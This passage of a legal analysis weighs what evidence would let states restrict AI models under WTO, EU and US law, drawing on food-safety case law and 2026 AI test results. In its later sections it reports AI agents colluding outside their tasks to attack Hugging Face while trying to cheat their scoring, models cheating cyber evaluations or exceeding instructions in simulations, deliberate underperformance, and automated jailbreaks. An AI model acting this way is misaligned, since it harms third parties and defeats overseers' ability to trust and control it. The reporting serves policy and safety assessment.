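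This standard suits a field in which experts disagree about how much a chatbot adds to what a would-be attacker can find in a library. A government can rely on the more worried researchers, and its opponent cannot win simply by showing that more experts disagree with them.

The minority-opinion rule hardly mattered in the asbestos case itself, though, because all four scientists who advised the panel agreed that chrysotile was dangerous, and international bodies had recognised since 1977 that it causes cancer. In the hormones case, the European Communities did have a dissenting expert, but his opinion failed because it was not specific enough. A minority view about a model will probably succeed only if the researchers who hold it have studied the ability in question.

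### Provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient

The SPS Agreement has a separate rule for a state that cannot yet assess a risk properly. Article 5.7 allows it to adopt a provisional measure if it meets four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The measure is based on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The state tries to obtain the information it needs for a more objective assessment.
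4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Evidence is "insufficient" under Article 5.7 only when there is too little of it for an adequate risk assessment. Uncertainty that remains after years of research is not enough by itself. Japan restricted American apples because it feared fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. In 2003 the Appellate Body held that Japan could not use Article 5.7, because scientists had already studied the disease thoroughly.

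The facts of a new frontier model would fit this rule much better than those of fire blight did. When a developer releases a model, outsiders may have had only days to test it, and they may learn little about its new abilities from studies of its predecessor. A government could block the model for a few months, test it and then decide whether to allow it.

The rule is only an analogy, because the SPS Agreement covers a limited set of dangers, such as pests, animal and plant diseases, and contaminants or toxins in food. A model that helps someone make a pathogen does not carry the pathogen across the border. GATT and GATS have no equivalent provision, so a state that blocks a model has to satisfy the ordinary exceptions as soon as the block takes effect.

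In *EC–Asbestos*, the Appellate Body borrowed ways of judging evidence from SPS law and applied them to GATT. This gives a state only weak support for relying on Article 5.7 under GATT, because that article is a separate permission that WTO members agreed on for one treaty. A more promising approach is to write Article 5.7's conditions into the national measure, with an end date and a duty to keep testing. These would make the measure less restrictive and easier to defend as necessary, though the state would still need the required proof.

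### The precautionary principle in EU law

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a risk before science has established it with certainty. In *EC–Hormones*, the European Communities argued that the principle was a rule of general international law. The Appellate Body did not decide the point but held that the principle could not override the requirement of a risk assessment. EU courts give the principle a larger role and developed it mainly in disputes about food.

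In *Sandoz* (1983), the Netherlands refused to let a company sell muesli bars and drinks with added vitamins that were lawfully on sale in other member states. Too much of some vitamins over a long period can be harmful, but scientists could not say exactly how much. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that, where there are no common EU rules, a member state may decide how strictly to protect health while such uncertainty lasts. But the state may not make the importer prove that its product is harmless. The state can ask for any information the importer has, but must judge the danger itself.

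If a member state applied *Sandoz* to AI, it could require a French developer to hand over its test results, but it could not justify a ban merely because the developer had failed to prove its model safe. EU legislation can put the burden of proof on the company, as it does for medicines, which companies may not sell until an authority has approved them. The AI Act does not require such approval for general-purpose models.

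*Pfizer* (2002) set out how much evidence EU authorities need to restrict a product as a precaution. The EU had withdrawn its approval for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass to people. Its own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the ban. Authorities cannot rely on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture, but they do not have to wait for conclusive evidence that the risk is real. They may depart from their experts' advice if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

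Under the judgment, how much risk an authority must tolerate also depends partly on how serious the possible harm is, including whether it could be reversed. EU courts intervene in the EU institutions' complex scientific assessments only when there is a manifest error or a similar failing. The Commission would benefit from this limited review if it ordered a developer to withdraw a model under the AI Act.

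*Commission v Denmark* (2003) applied the principle to a member state. Denmark refused to allow foods with added vitamins or minerals unless its population needed the extra nutrients. The Court said that a state may act on inconclusive studies if the risk, should it materialise, would be likely to cause real harm to health. The state must first assess the risk in detail, using the latest research. Denmark lost because it banned enriched foods systematically, without distinguishing between nutrients or the amounts added. A state that excluded every AI model above a certain size because some large models are dangerous would face a similar objection.

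In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia*, also from 2003, Italy suspended trade in foods from several types of genetically modified maize. The companies had brought these foods to market through a simplified EU procedure, without a full safety assessment. EU law let a state suspend trade in such foods if it had detailed grounds for thinking them dangerous. The Court held that Italy could rely on precaution even if missing data prevented a full assessment. But Italy first had to assess the risk as fully as the circumstances allowed, and that assessment had to show more than a hypothetical danger.

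For AI, this last judgment is the most useful guide to incomplete evidence. If a developer refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards, a national authority could test the public version, study similar models and consult outside experts. A court could then accept that the authority had done what was possible. An authority that had not even used the public version would probably lose.

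### Fidenato: when common rules demand more

Italy tried again in 2013, this time by banning farmers from growing MON 810, a genetically modified maize. It lost in the CJEU's *Fidenato and Others* (2017) because EU legislation on such crops sets a higher standard of proof than the general precautionary principle.

The EU had authorised MON 810 maize in 1998. In April 2013 Italy sent the Commission two national studies and asked it to ban cultivation. The Commission saw no urgent need, but asked the European Food Safety Authority to examine the studies. Italy imposed its own ban in July without waiting for the result. In September the authority reported that the studies contained no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures. Italy prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers for growing the maize anyway, and they challenged the ban.

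Two EU regulations set different thresholds:

| | General food law | Law on authorised genetically modified food |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | A possibility of harmful effects, after it has assessed the available information | That the product is evidently likely to cause a serious risk |
| Scientific uncertainty | May persist | New evidence, from reliable scientific data, must establish a significant risk |
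| Products covered | All food, including products that no authority has ever approved | Products that have passed an EU safety assessment |

The Court held that Italy could not use the lower threshold to avoid the higher one. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) attributes the result to pre-emption, meaning the EU legislature had already set the balance between EU and national control of these crops. In *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends* (2018), Corcione interprets the judgment as confirming the Court's strict approach to national emergency measures.

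*Fidenato* also lets a state adopt its own emergency measure if it has told the Commission that one is needed and the Commission has not acted. The state may keep the measure until the EU decides otherwise. National courts can still examine whether the evidence meets the higher threshold.

The Court's reason for the higher threshold does not fully apply to AI. The Court could reasonably demand strong new evidence against MON 810 because EU authorities had already examined the maize. A general-purpose model does not need EU approval before its release. A government could therefore argue that such a model is more like an ordinary, unassessed food, for which precaution is enough to justify a restriction.

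That argument helps only where a government still has power to act. Under the E-Commerce Directive, for example, Finland can block a model hosted in France if it poses a "serious and grave risk" to one of the four permitted interests. By analogy with *Fidenato*, Finland could use precaution to interpret these words, but not to replace them with a lower standard. The AI Act gives Finland no emergency power over models that only the Commission may supervise, so Finland has no such standard to interpret for them.

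### US interstate trade and the security exceptions

American constitutional law has a similar rule for trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and the courts infer from this that states may not freely obstruct it. A state that discriminates against goods from other states must show that its law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no available non-discriminatory measure would serve it as well. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), a bait dealer had ordered 158,000 live golden shiners, a kind of minnow, despite Maine's ban on importing live baitfish. Maine feared that imports would bring parasites and foreign species into its lakes, but experts disagreed about the danger. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban, with one justice dissenting. It held that Maine could guard against a risk that scientists understood imperfectly, even if the risk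 might prove negligible. Nobody had yet developed an accepted way to sample baitfish for parasites, and Maine did not have to develop one at an uncertain cost. The dealer was free to do so himself, and a reliable test might have left Maine unable to justify the ban. The judgment does not bind a WTO panel or an EU court, but a state with no reliable way to test an AI model faces a very similar problem.

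The WTO's security exceptions require much less evidence about the product than the general exceptions do, because a state that can point to an emergency or another listed circumstance has to pass only the plausibility check. A single inconclusive test of the model would probably be enough for that check, but it might not prove any danger under the general exceptions.

### Should catastrophic stakes lower the required probability?

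*EC–Hormones* and *Pfizer* set no minimum probability of harm, and some lawyers think that for AI even a very low probability should be enough to justify action. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. According to the paper, experts agree that the risk is not zero, though not on its size, and the stakes are too high for scientific uncertainty to excuse inaction.

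A duty to regulate AI is not the same as permission to restrict trade, since a state could fulfil the duty with rules that apply equally to domestic and foreign models. But the argument about stakes can also support a restriction. In its simplest form, a ban is worthwhile if:

**fall in yearly probability of the catastrophe × deaths it would cause > deaths the ban itself causes each year**

As an invented example, suppose a ban would cause 50 more deaths a year because hospitals would lose a model that helps them diagnose patients.

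| Deaths in the catastrophe | Fall in yearly probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 10 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 500 million | 1 in 10 million |

Higher stakes can also make up for doubtful evidence. Suppose a study finds that the ban would reduce the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, but a tribunal thinks the study has only a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If the ban achieves nothing when the study is wrong, the expected reduction is 1 in 10,000. That would justify the ban if the catastrophe would kill 5 million people, but not if it would kill 50,000.

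Critics can object that this reasoning would allow a state to ban any technology. No test can distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 million from zero, so nobody can prove that a risk is too small to matter, and a government only has to imagine a large enough disaster. For example, a state could ban internet-connected kettles because someone might hack millions of them, switch them on at the same moment and bring down a continent's power grid in midwinter.

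The same reasoning can also favour keeping the technology, because a banned model might have helped scientists find a vaccine in the next epidemic. If an unproven 1 in 10 million chance that a model causes a catastrophe counts against it, an equally unproven chance that it prevents one should count in its favour. The result then depends on which hypothetical disaster the government considers.

Defenders can reply that the stakes should count only after the state has produced evidence that the harm can happen and how it would happen. The case law supports this order. In *EC–Hormones*, the Appellate Body excluded theoretical uncertainty but refused to set a minimum size of risk, and said panels should bear in mind that responsible governments are commonly cautious about irreversible harm, such as death. In *EC–Asbestos*, it repeated that the more vital the interest, the more easily a panel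 will accept a measure as necessary. *Pfizer* similarly excludes conjecture but allows an authority to consider how severe the harm would be. On this approach, the kettle stays on sale unless the state has evidence that an attacker could take over enough kettles to bring down the grid. Evidence about the model's benefits has to meet the same standard.

The reply deals with most technologies, but it also greatly weakens the argument, because the largest imagined catastrophes usually have the least evidence. The argument works best for biological weapons, because an attacker has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it, and researchers can study how much a model helps with many of these steps without carrying out an attack.

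Loss of control is harder to prove. A test can show that a model ignored an instruction, but nobody has observed the later steps by which such a model would kill millions of people. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A panel would probably treat the survey much as the Appellate Body treated the lone cancer estimate in *EC–Hormones*, since the respondents had not assessed the model in dispute. A state might do better to claim a smaller harm, such as a model disrupting hospital computers. It would have to show a higher probability of that harm, but it could test most of the steps leading to it.

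## Testing claims about AI models against the legal standards

Almost all public evidence about dangerous AI models comes from tests, or from incidents that began as tests. A state that relies on this evidence under the WTO's general exceptions or EU law has to link the evidence to the harm it fears and to the model it is restricting. Whether the state can do so depends on who ran the test, which version of the model they tested and how closely the conditions resembled real use.

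### Who makes the claim and who has checked it

| Kind of evidence | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own assessment | What the model did in the developer's tests, and what the developer knew | The developer chooses the tests and decides what to publish |
| An outside test or inquiry that the developer arranges | What independent experts found in the material they received | The developer may set the scope and control access |
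| A government institute's test | What the model did under a published method | The institute often needs the developer's cooperation |
| Undisclosed intelligence | Possibly what real attackers are planning, which no test can reveal | The other side cannot check it |
| Extrapolation | How fast models have improved so far | It is not evidence about the particular model in dispute |

A developer's warning about its own product may be partly publicity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a dispute over whether Anthropic exaggerated the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests and had been released without catastrophe.

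A tribunal would want the results behind such a warning. Developers publish many of these results in a "system card", which can mix several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, for example, covers task-based tests, an internal survey and external testing of how well the model works autonomously. A survey of a company's own staff deserves much less weight than a test that outsiders can repeat.

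Extrapolated trends are even weaker evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the first rate, the tasks would be almost three times as long after a year, and at the second, almost six times. Two new models then exceeded both trends. A government could reasonably cite these figures when drafting a law, but they don't prove what a particular model can do.

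Test conditions can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a shortcut that would not work elsewhere. It also found that models solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a low score may reflect the limit testers set.

Testers also often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full capability. Customers of a hosted model receive the version with safeguards, so a state that bans it also needs evidence that users can get around them. For open-weight models, testing without safeguards is the right approach, because users can remove most of them.

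### A laboratory trial of biological misuse

Frontier models are now far better than experts with doctorates at answering biology questions, according to AISI, but knowledge alone does not make them as useful in a laboratory as a trained researcher. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help beginners with practical work.

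In a randomized study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

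The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the group without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

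A developer's government could cite this trial as evidence that even unfiltered models give novices little practical help, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success on the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When they combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

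A restricting state could point out that the group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. It could add that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences but newer specialised tools reduce this weakness, and that a trained biologist might get much more out of the models. The complainant could reply that the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

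Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Under *EC–Hormones*, the trial is therefore a general study that neither side can rely on alone in a dispute about a later model. Its method would be more useful to a state than its result, but if the danger were urgent, the state could not wait for an eight-week trial before imposing a ban.

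### What "cannot rule out" is worth

The trial included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to the model a month before the trial began, because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The trial did not contradict Anthropic's assessment, since its results were too uncertain to rule out serious help.

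Developers say they "cannot rule out" a risk when they compare a model with thresholds in their own safety policies. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview reports evaluations for two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel weapons. If tests leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a cautious developer adds safeguards as though it had. The phrase "cannot rule out" therefore reflects a decision about precautions, and a court cannot infer from it how likely the harm is.

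If the phrase means only that nobody can prove a negative, it describes the theoretical uncertainty that *EC–Hormones* excluded. But if the developer reached its conclusion because the model correctly answered most of the questions about growing a pathogen, those answers are evidence. A state should therefore obtain the test results rather than just quote the conclusion.

The statement still has some value by itself. It comes from the company that knows the model best, so that company's government could hardly dismiss the danger as pure conjecture. Under EU law, which allows authorities to act on inconclusive evidence, it would be a good reason to begin a full assessment. But the developer can reply that it was describing the model without the new safeguards, while the state is banning the version that has them.

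A developer's finding that its model did not reach a threshold is also weak evidence of safety, because the developer chose the threshold. A model could fall just short of it and still help an attacker.

### Simulated cyber-attacks

The evidence on cyber misuse is stronger, because testers can let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI built one such simulation, "The Last Ones", in which the attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

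AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives AISI's results from the following month. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, and CAISI (2026) published the results.

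| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Not reported | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not reported | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

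According to CAISI, Kimi K3's one success indicates that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders or security software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. AISI says that for the same reasons it cannot be sure Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

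Ten attempts are also very few, so a model that succeeds once could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could also be luck. At success rates like these, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

But an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the true success rate is 10 per cent, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full attempt with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, costs about $46. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only if defenders notice the failed attempts.

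A separate test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI calls the assessment preliminary and notes that its overall score for the model rests on this one set of tasks.

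The assessment would help a state that wanted to ban Kimi K3 prove that the model posed a danger, but it would also show that the state was admitting more capable American models. The state could answer that developers can maintain the safeguards on the public versions of those models, whereas anyone can remove Kimi K3's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) opposes a British ban on Chinese open-weight models, partly because a ban would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American developers' fees.

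The institutes published their results on 23 July, a week after the model became available as a hosted service and four days before the planned deadline for releasing its weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the developer later released them. A government that wanted to act on this test before the weights were public would have had only days to do so.

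The most useful figure for the export order is AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability. A state that withholds a closed model from foreigners could argue that doing so gives defenders about that long to prepare. AISI does not know whether the gap will last. Its estimate also covers only cyber capability, so a state could not use it to argue about biological weapons.

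### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence on loss of control comes from the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit research group, and a colleague from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises investigating how its AI agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to find out how their test was automatically scored so that they could cheat.

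These findings weaken Woodward and Rogoyski's argument that the models only did what the company had told them to do, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. But Woodward and Rogoyski are still right to criticise the company's precautions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that, according to OpenAI's report, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

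The intrusion shows that advanced agents can work together outside their instructions for days and harm another company. It is much weaker evidence about the models that customers use. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test.

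In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This is compatible with METR's finding, because the phrase does not cover models already on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thought the cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

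A tribunal would probably give METR's findings considerable weight, though the investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long records. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admitted that it had considered how the report's wording might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

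Similar events elsewhere make it harder to blame one company's research model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. In September AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But in all these cases, testers had asked the agents to attack computer systems, so a state would have to infer that a model might also exceed its instructions on ordinary customer tasks, such as sorting invoices.

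### The three standard cases

Suppose each restricting state has evidence about as good as the best public evidence from 2026. For the hosted-model ban, a government test finds that the model gives expert answers about growing a pathogen when its safeguards are off. For the open-weights ban, the model repeatedly breaks into other systems against its instructions during cyber simulations. For the export order, the model, with its safeguards off, completes a simulated network attack in six out of ten attempts.

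| Case | WTO general exceptions | EU law | WTO security exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted-model ban | Probably insufficient, because the test was not of the version that customers use | Better prospects for a temporary order, after as full an assessment as possible, but the risk must be "serious and grave" | Enough for the plausibility check, but the state also needs an emergency or another listed circumstance |
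| Open-weights ban | Insufficient for mass harm; possibly sufficient for a smaller harm, such as disrupted hospital computers | Could support a "serious and substantiated concern" if the Commission acts; a member state has little power to act alone | Probably fails, because the state must also explain how the model threatens its essential security |
| Export order | Needs no justification for most hosted access; for weights that count as goods, probably enough to prove a danger to poorly defended hospitals or utilities | Proves a capability, but not a reason to cut off customers in other member states | Enough for the plausibility check, but only for supply to foreign armed forces or during an emergency |

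The first state could strengthen its case with fairly little extra work. Its testers could put the same questions to the public version of the model and record how often they got past the filters. *EC–Hormones* allows a state to count foreseeable misuse, so a reliable bypass would make the test relevant to the service people use. The state would also have to show that the model's answers help more than those of models it still allows.

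For the open-weights ban, the state should test whether the model enters other systems without permission during ordinary office work. At present, the state has to infer this from cyber simulations. If the model does enter other systems, the state could then run it on a copy of a hospital's network and measure how much damage it does.

The export order lacks evidence from a test against a network with active defenders. AISI is developing such tests. Even a convincing result would not solve the EU problem, because the model is equally capable whether the customer is in France or Germany.

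### Can an unverified safety claim defeat a restriction?

A developer's unverified safety claim is rarely enough to defeat a restriction. But under the WTO's general exceptions and EU free movement law, a state with no specific evidence of danger loses regardless of what the developer claims. Once the state has produced good evidence, the complainant needs test results of its own.

A safety claim is useful mainly for showing that a milder measure would work. The complainant might argue that the developer's biology filter makes a ban unnecessary. If the developer has published no results for the filter, the state can easily explain why the filter falls short. The state can also cite research on safeguards in general, such as the automated technique AISI published in February 2026, which produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

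The developer of an open-weight model might say that it removed dangerous material from the data before training. AISI tested this method on models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective, but that its effect might not last if users trained the models further. A claim that the model is safe at release could therefore be correct without answering the state's concern.

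Test results can also support a claim that a model is dangerous more firmly than a claim that it is safe. One completed attack shows that the model can do it, but ten failures may only mean that it had too little computing power or poor instructions. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which AISI has studied ways to detect. A developer that cites failed attempts as evidence of safety should therefore show how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

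### Evidence that only the developer holds

The developer usually has the most informative evidence, including test records, usage logs and the version of the model without safeguards. The UK has one of the leading government testing institutes, AISI, but depends on voluntary agreements to see models before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The British AI minister later said that AISI was testing the latest generation but did not name all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

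The developer's home government would be the complainant in a dispute over the hosted-model ban, so it could challenge the ban for lack of evidence after helping to keep that evidence from the restricting state.

WTO law has a partial remedy. A panel may request information from any member, and in *Canada–Aircraft* (1999) the Appellate Body held that members must provide it. Canada had refused to hand over details of how it financed aircraft sales. The Appellate Body said that a panel may, but need not, draw an adverse inference from such a refusal, which means concluding that the missing information would have hurt the party that withheld it. The restricting state should therefore ask the panel to request the developer's test results.

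The finding on MGA in *EC–Hormones* suggests that an adverse inference might not be enough for a state that had investigated nothing. But the treaty in that dispute expressly requires a risk assessment, which GATT and GATS do not, so an inference might help a state more in a dispute about an AI model. It would still be most useful if the state had also tested the public version itself.

EU law gives authorities better access, including the Commission's power to test models itself, but they still bear the burden of proof. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what an investigator should establish after an incident, including which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so an authority that needs to act quickly would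 have to rely on a narrower one.

Under the export order, the restricting state can compel its own developer to produce the evidence, while the foreign customers' governments have almost no evidence. If a panel asked the United States for the tests behind an order like the one of June 2026, and the United States refused without a security reason, the adverse inference would favour the complainant.

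### Secret evidence

A state may have good reasons to keep its evidence secret. A full record of a biology test could include the instructions that the state wants to keep from attackers, and an intelligence report could expose its source.

At the WTO, neither side may communicate with the panel without the other's knowledge. A panel can adopt special procedures for confidential material, such as letting only named lawyers and experts read it in a secure room, but the complainant must be able to see what the panel relies on. A state that considers even this limited disclosure too dangerous can withhold the evidence under paragraph (a) of the security exception, but it must then prove its case without that evidence.

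The Court of Justice has allowed somewhat more secrecy in free movement cases. In *ZZ* (2013), the United Kingdom had refused entry to a French citizen on public security grounds and would not show him all of its evidence. The Court held that he was entitled to know at least the essence of the grounds against him. The authorities could withhold the evidence itself only if they proved to the national court that disclosure would harm state security. That court then had to consider how much the secrecy reduced the evidence's value.

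If a court applied *ZZ* to a developer, Finland would have to do more than state that the model threatens public security. It could withhold the dangerous answers its biology test produced, but it would have to tell the developer what kind of help the model gave and which version gave it. The developer could then check whether its current filter blocks such answers.

The Commission faces a similar rule. In *Kadi* (2013), the EU had frozen a man's assets because it suspected him of supporting terrorism. The Court of Justice held that the EU authorities had to substantiate at least one sufficient reason for the freeze. If they would not produce the evidence for a reason, even to the Court, the Court could not treat that reason as proven. The freeze failed because they had produced no evidence for their allegations. A Commission decision to recall a model would be open to the same challenge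 if it relied on intelligence that no judge had seen.

Governments can avoid some of these problems by publishing test results without the dangerous details. The published assessment of Kimi K3 gives the tasks, the number of attempts and the success rates, but no working attack. For biology, a state could likewise publish its method and scores, and let a few independent experts from both sides read the answers.
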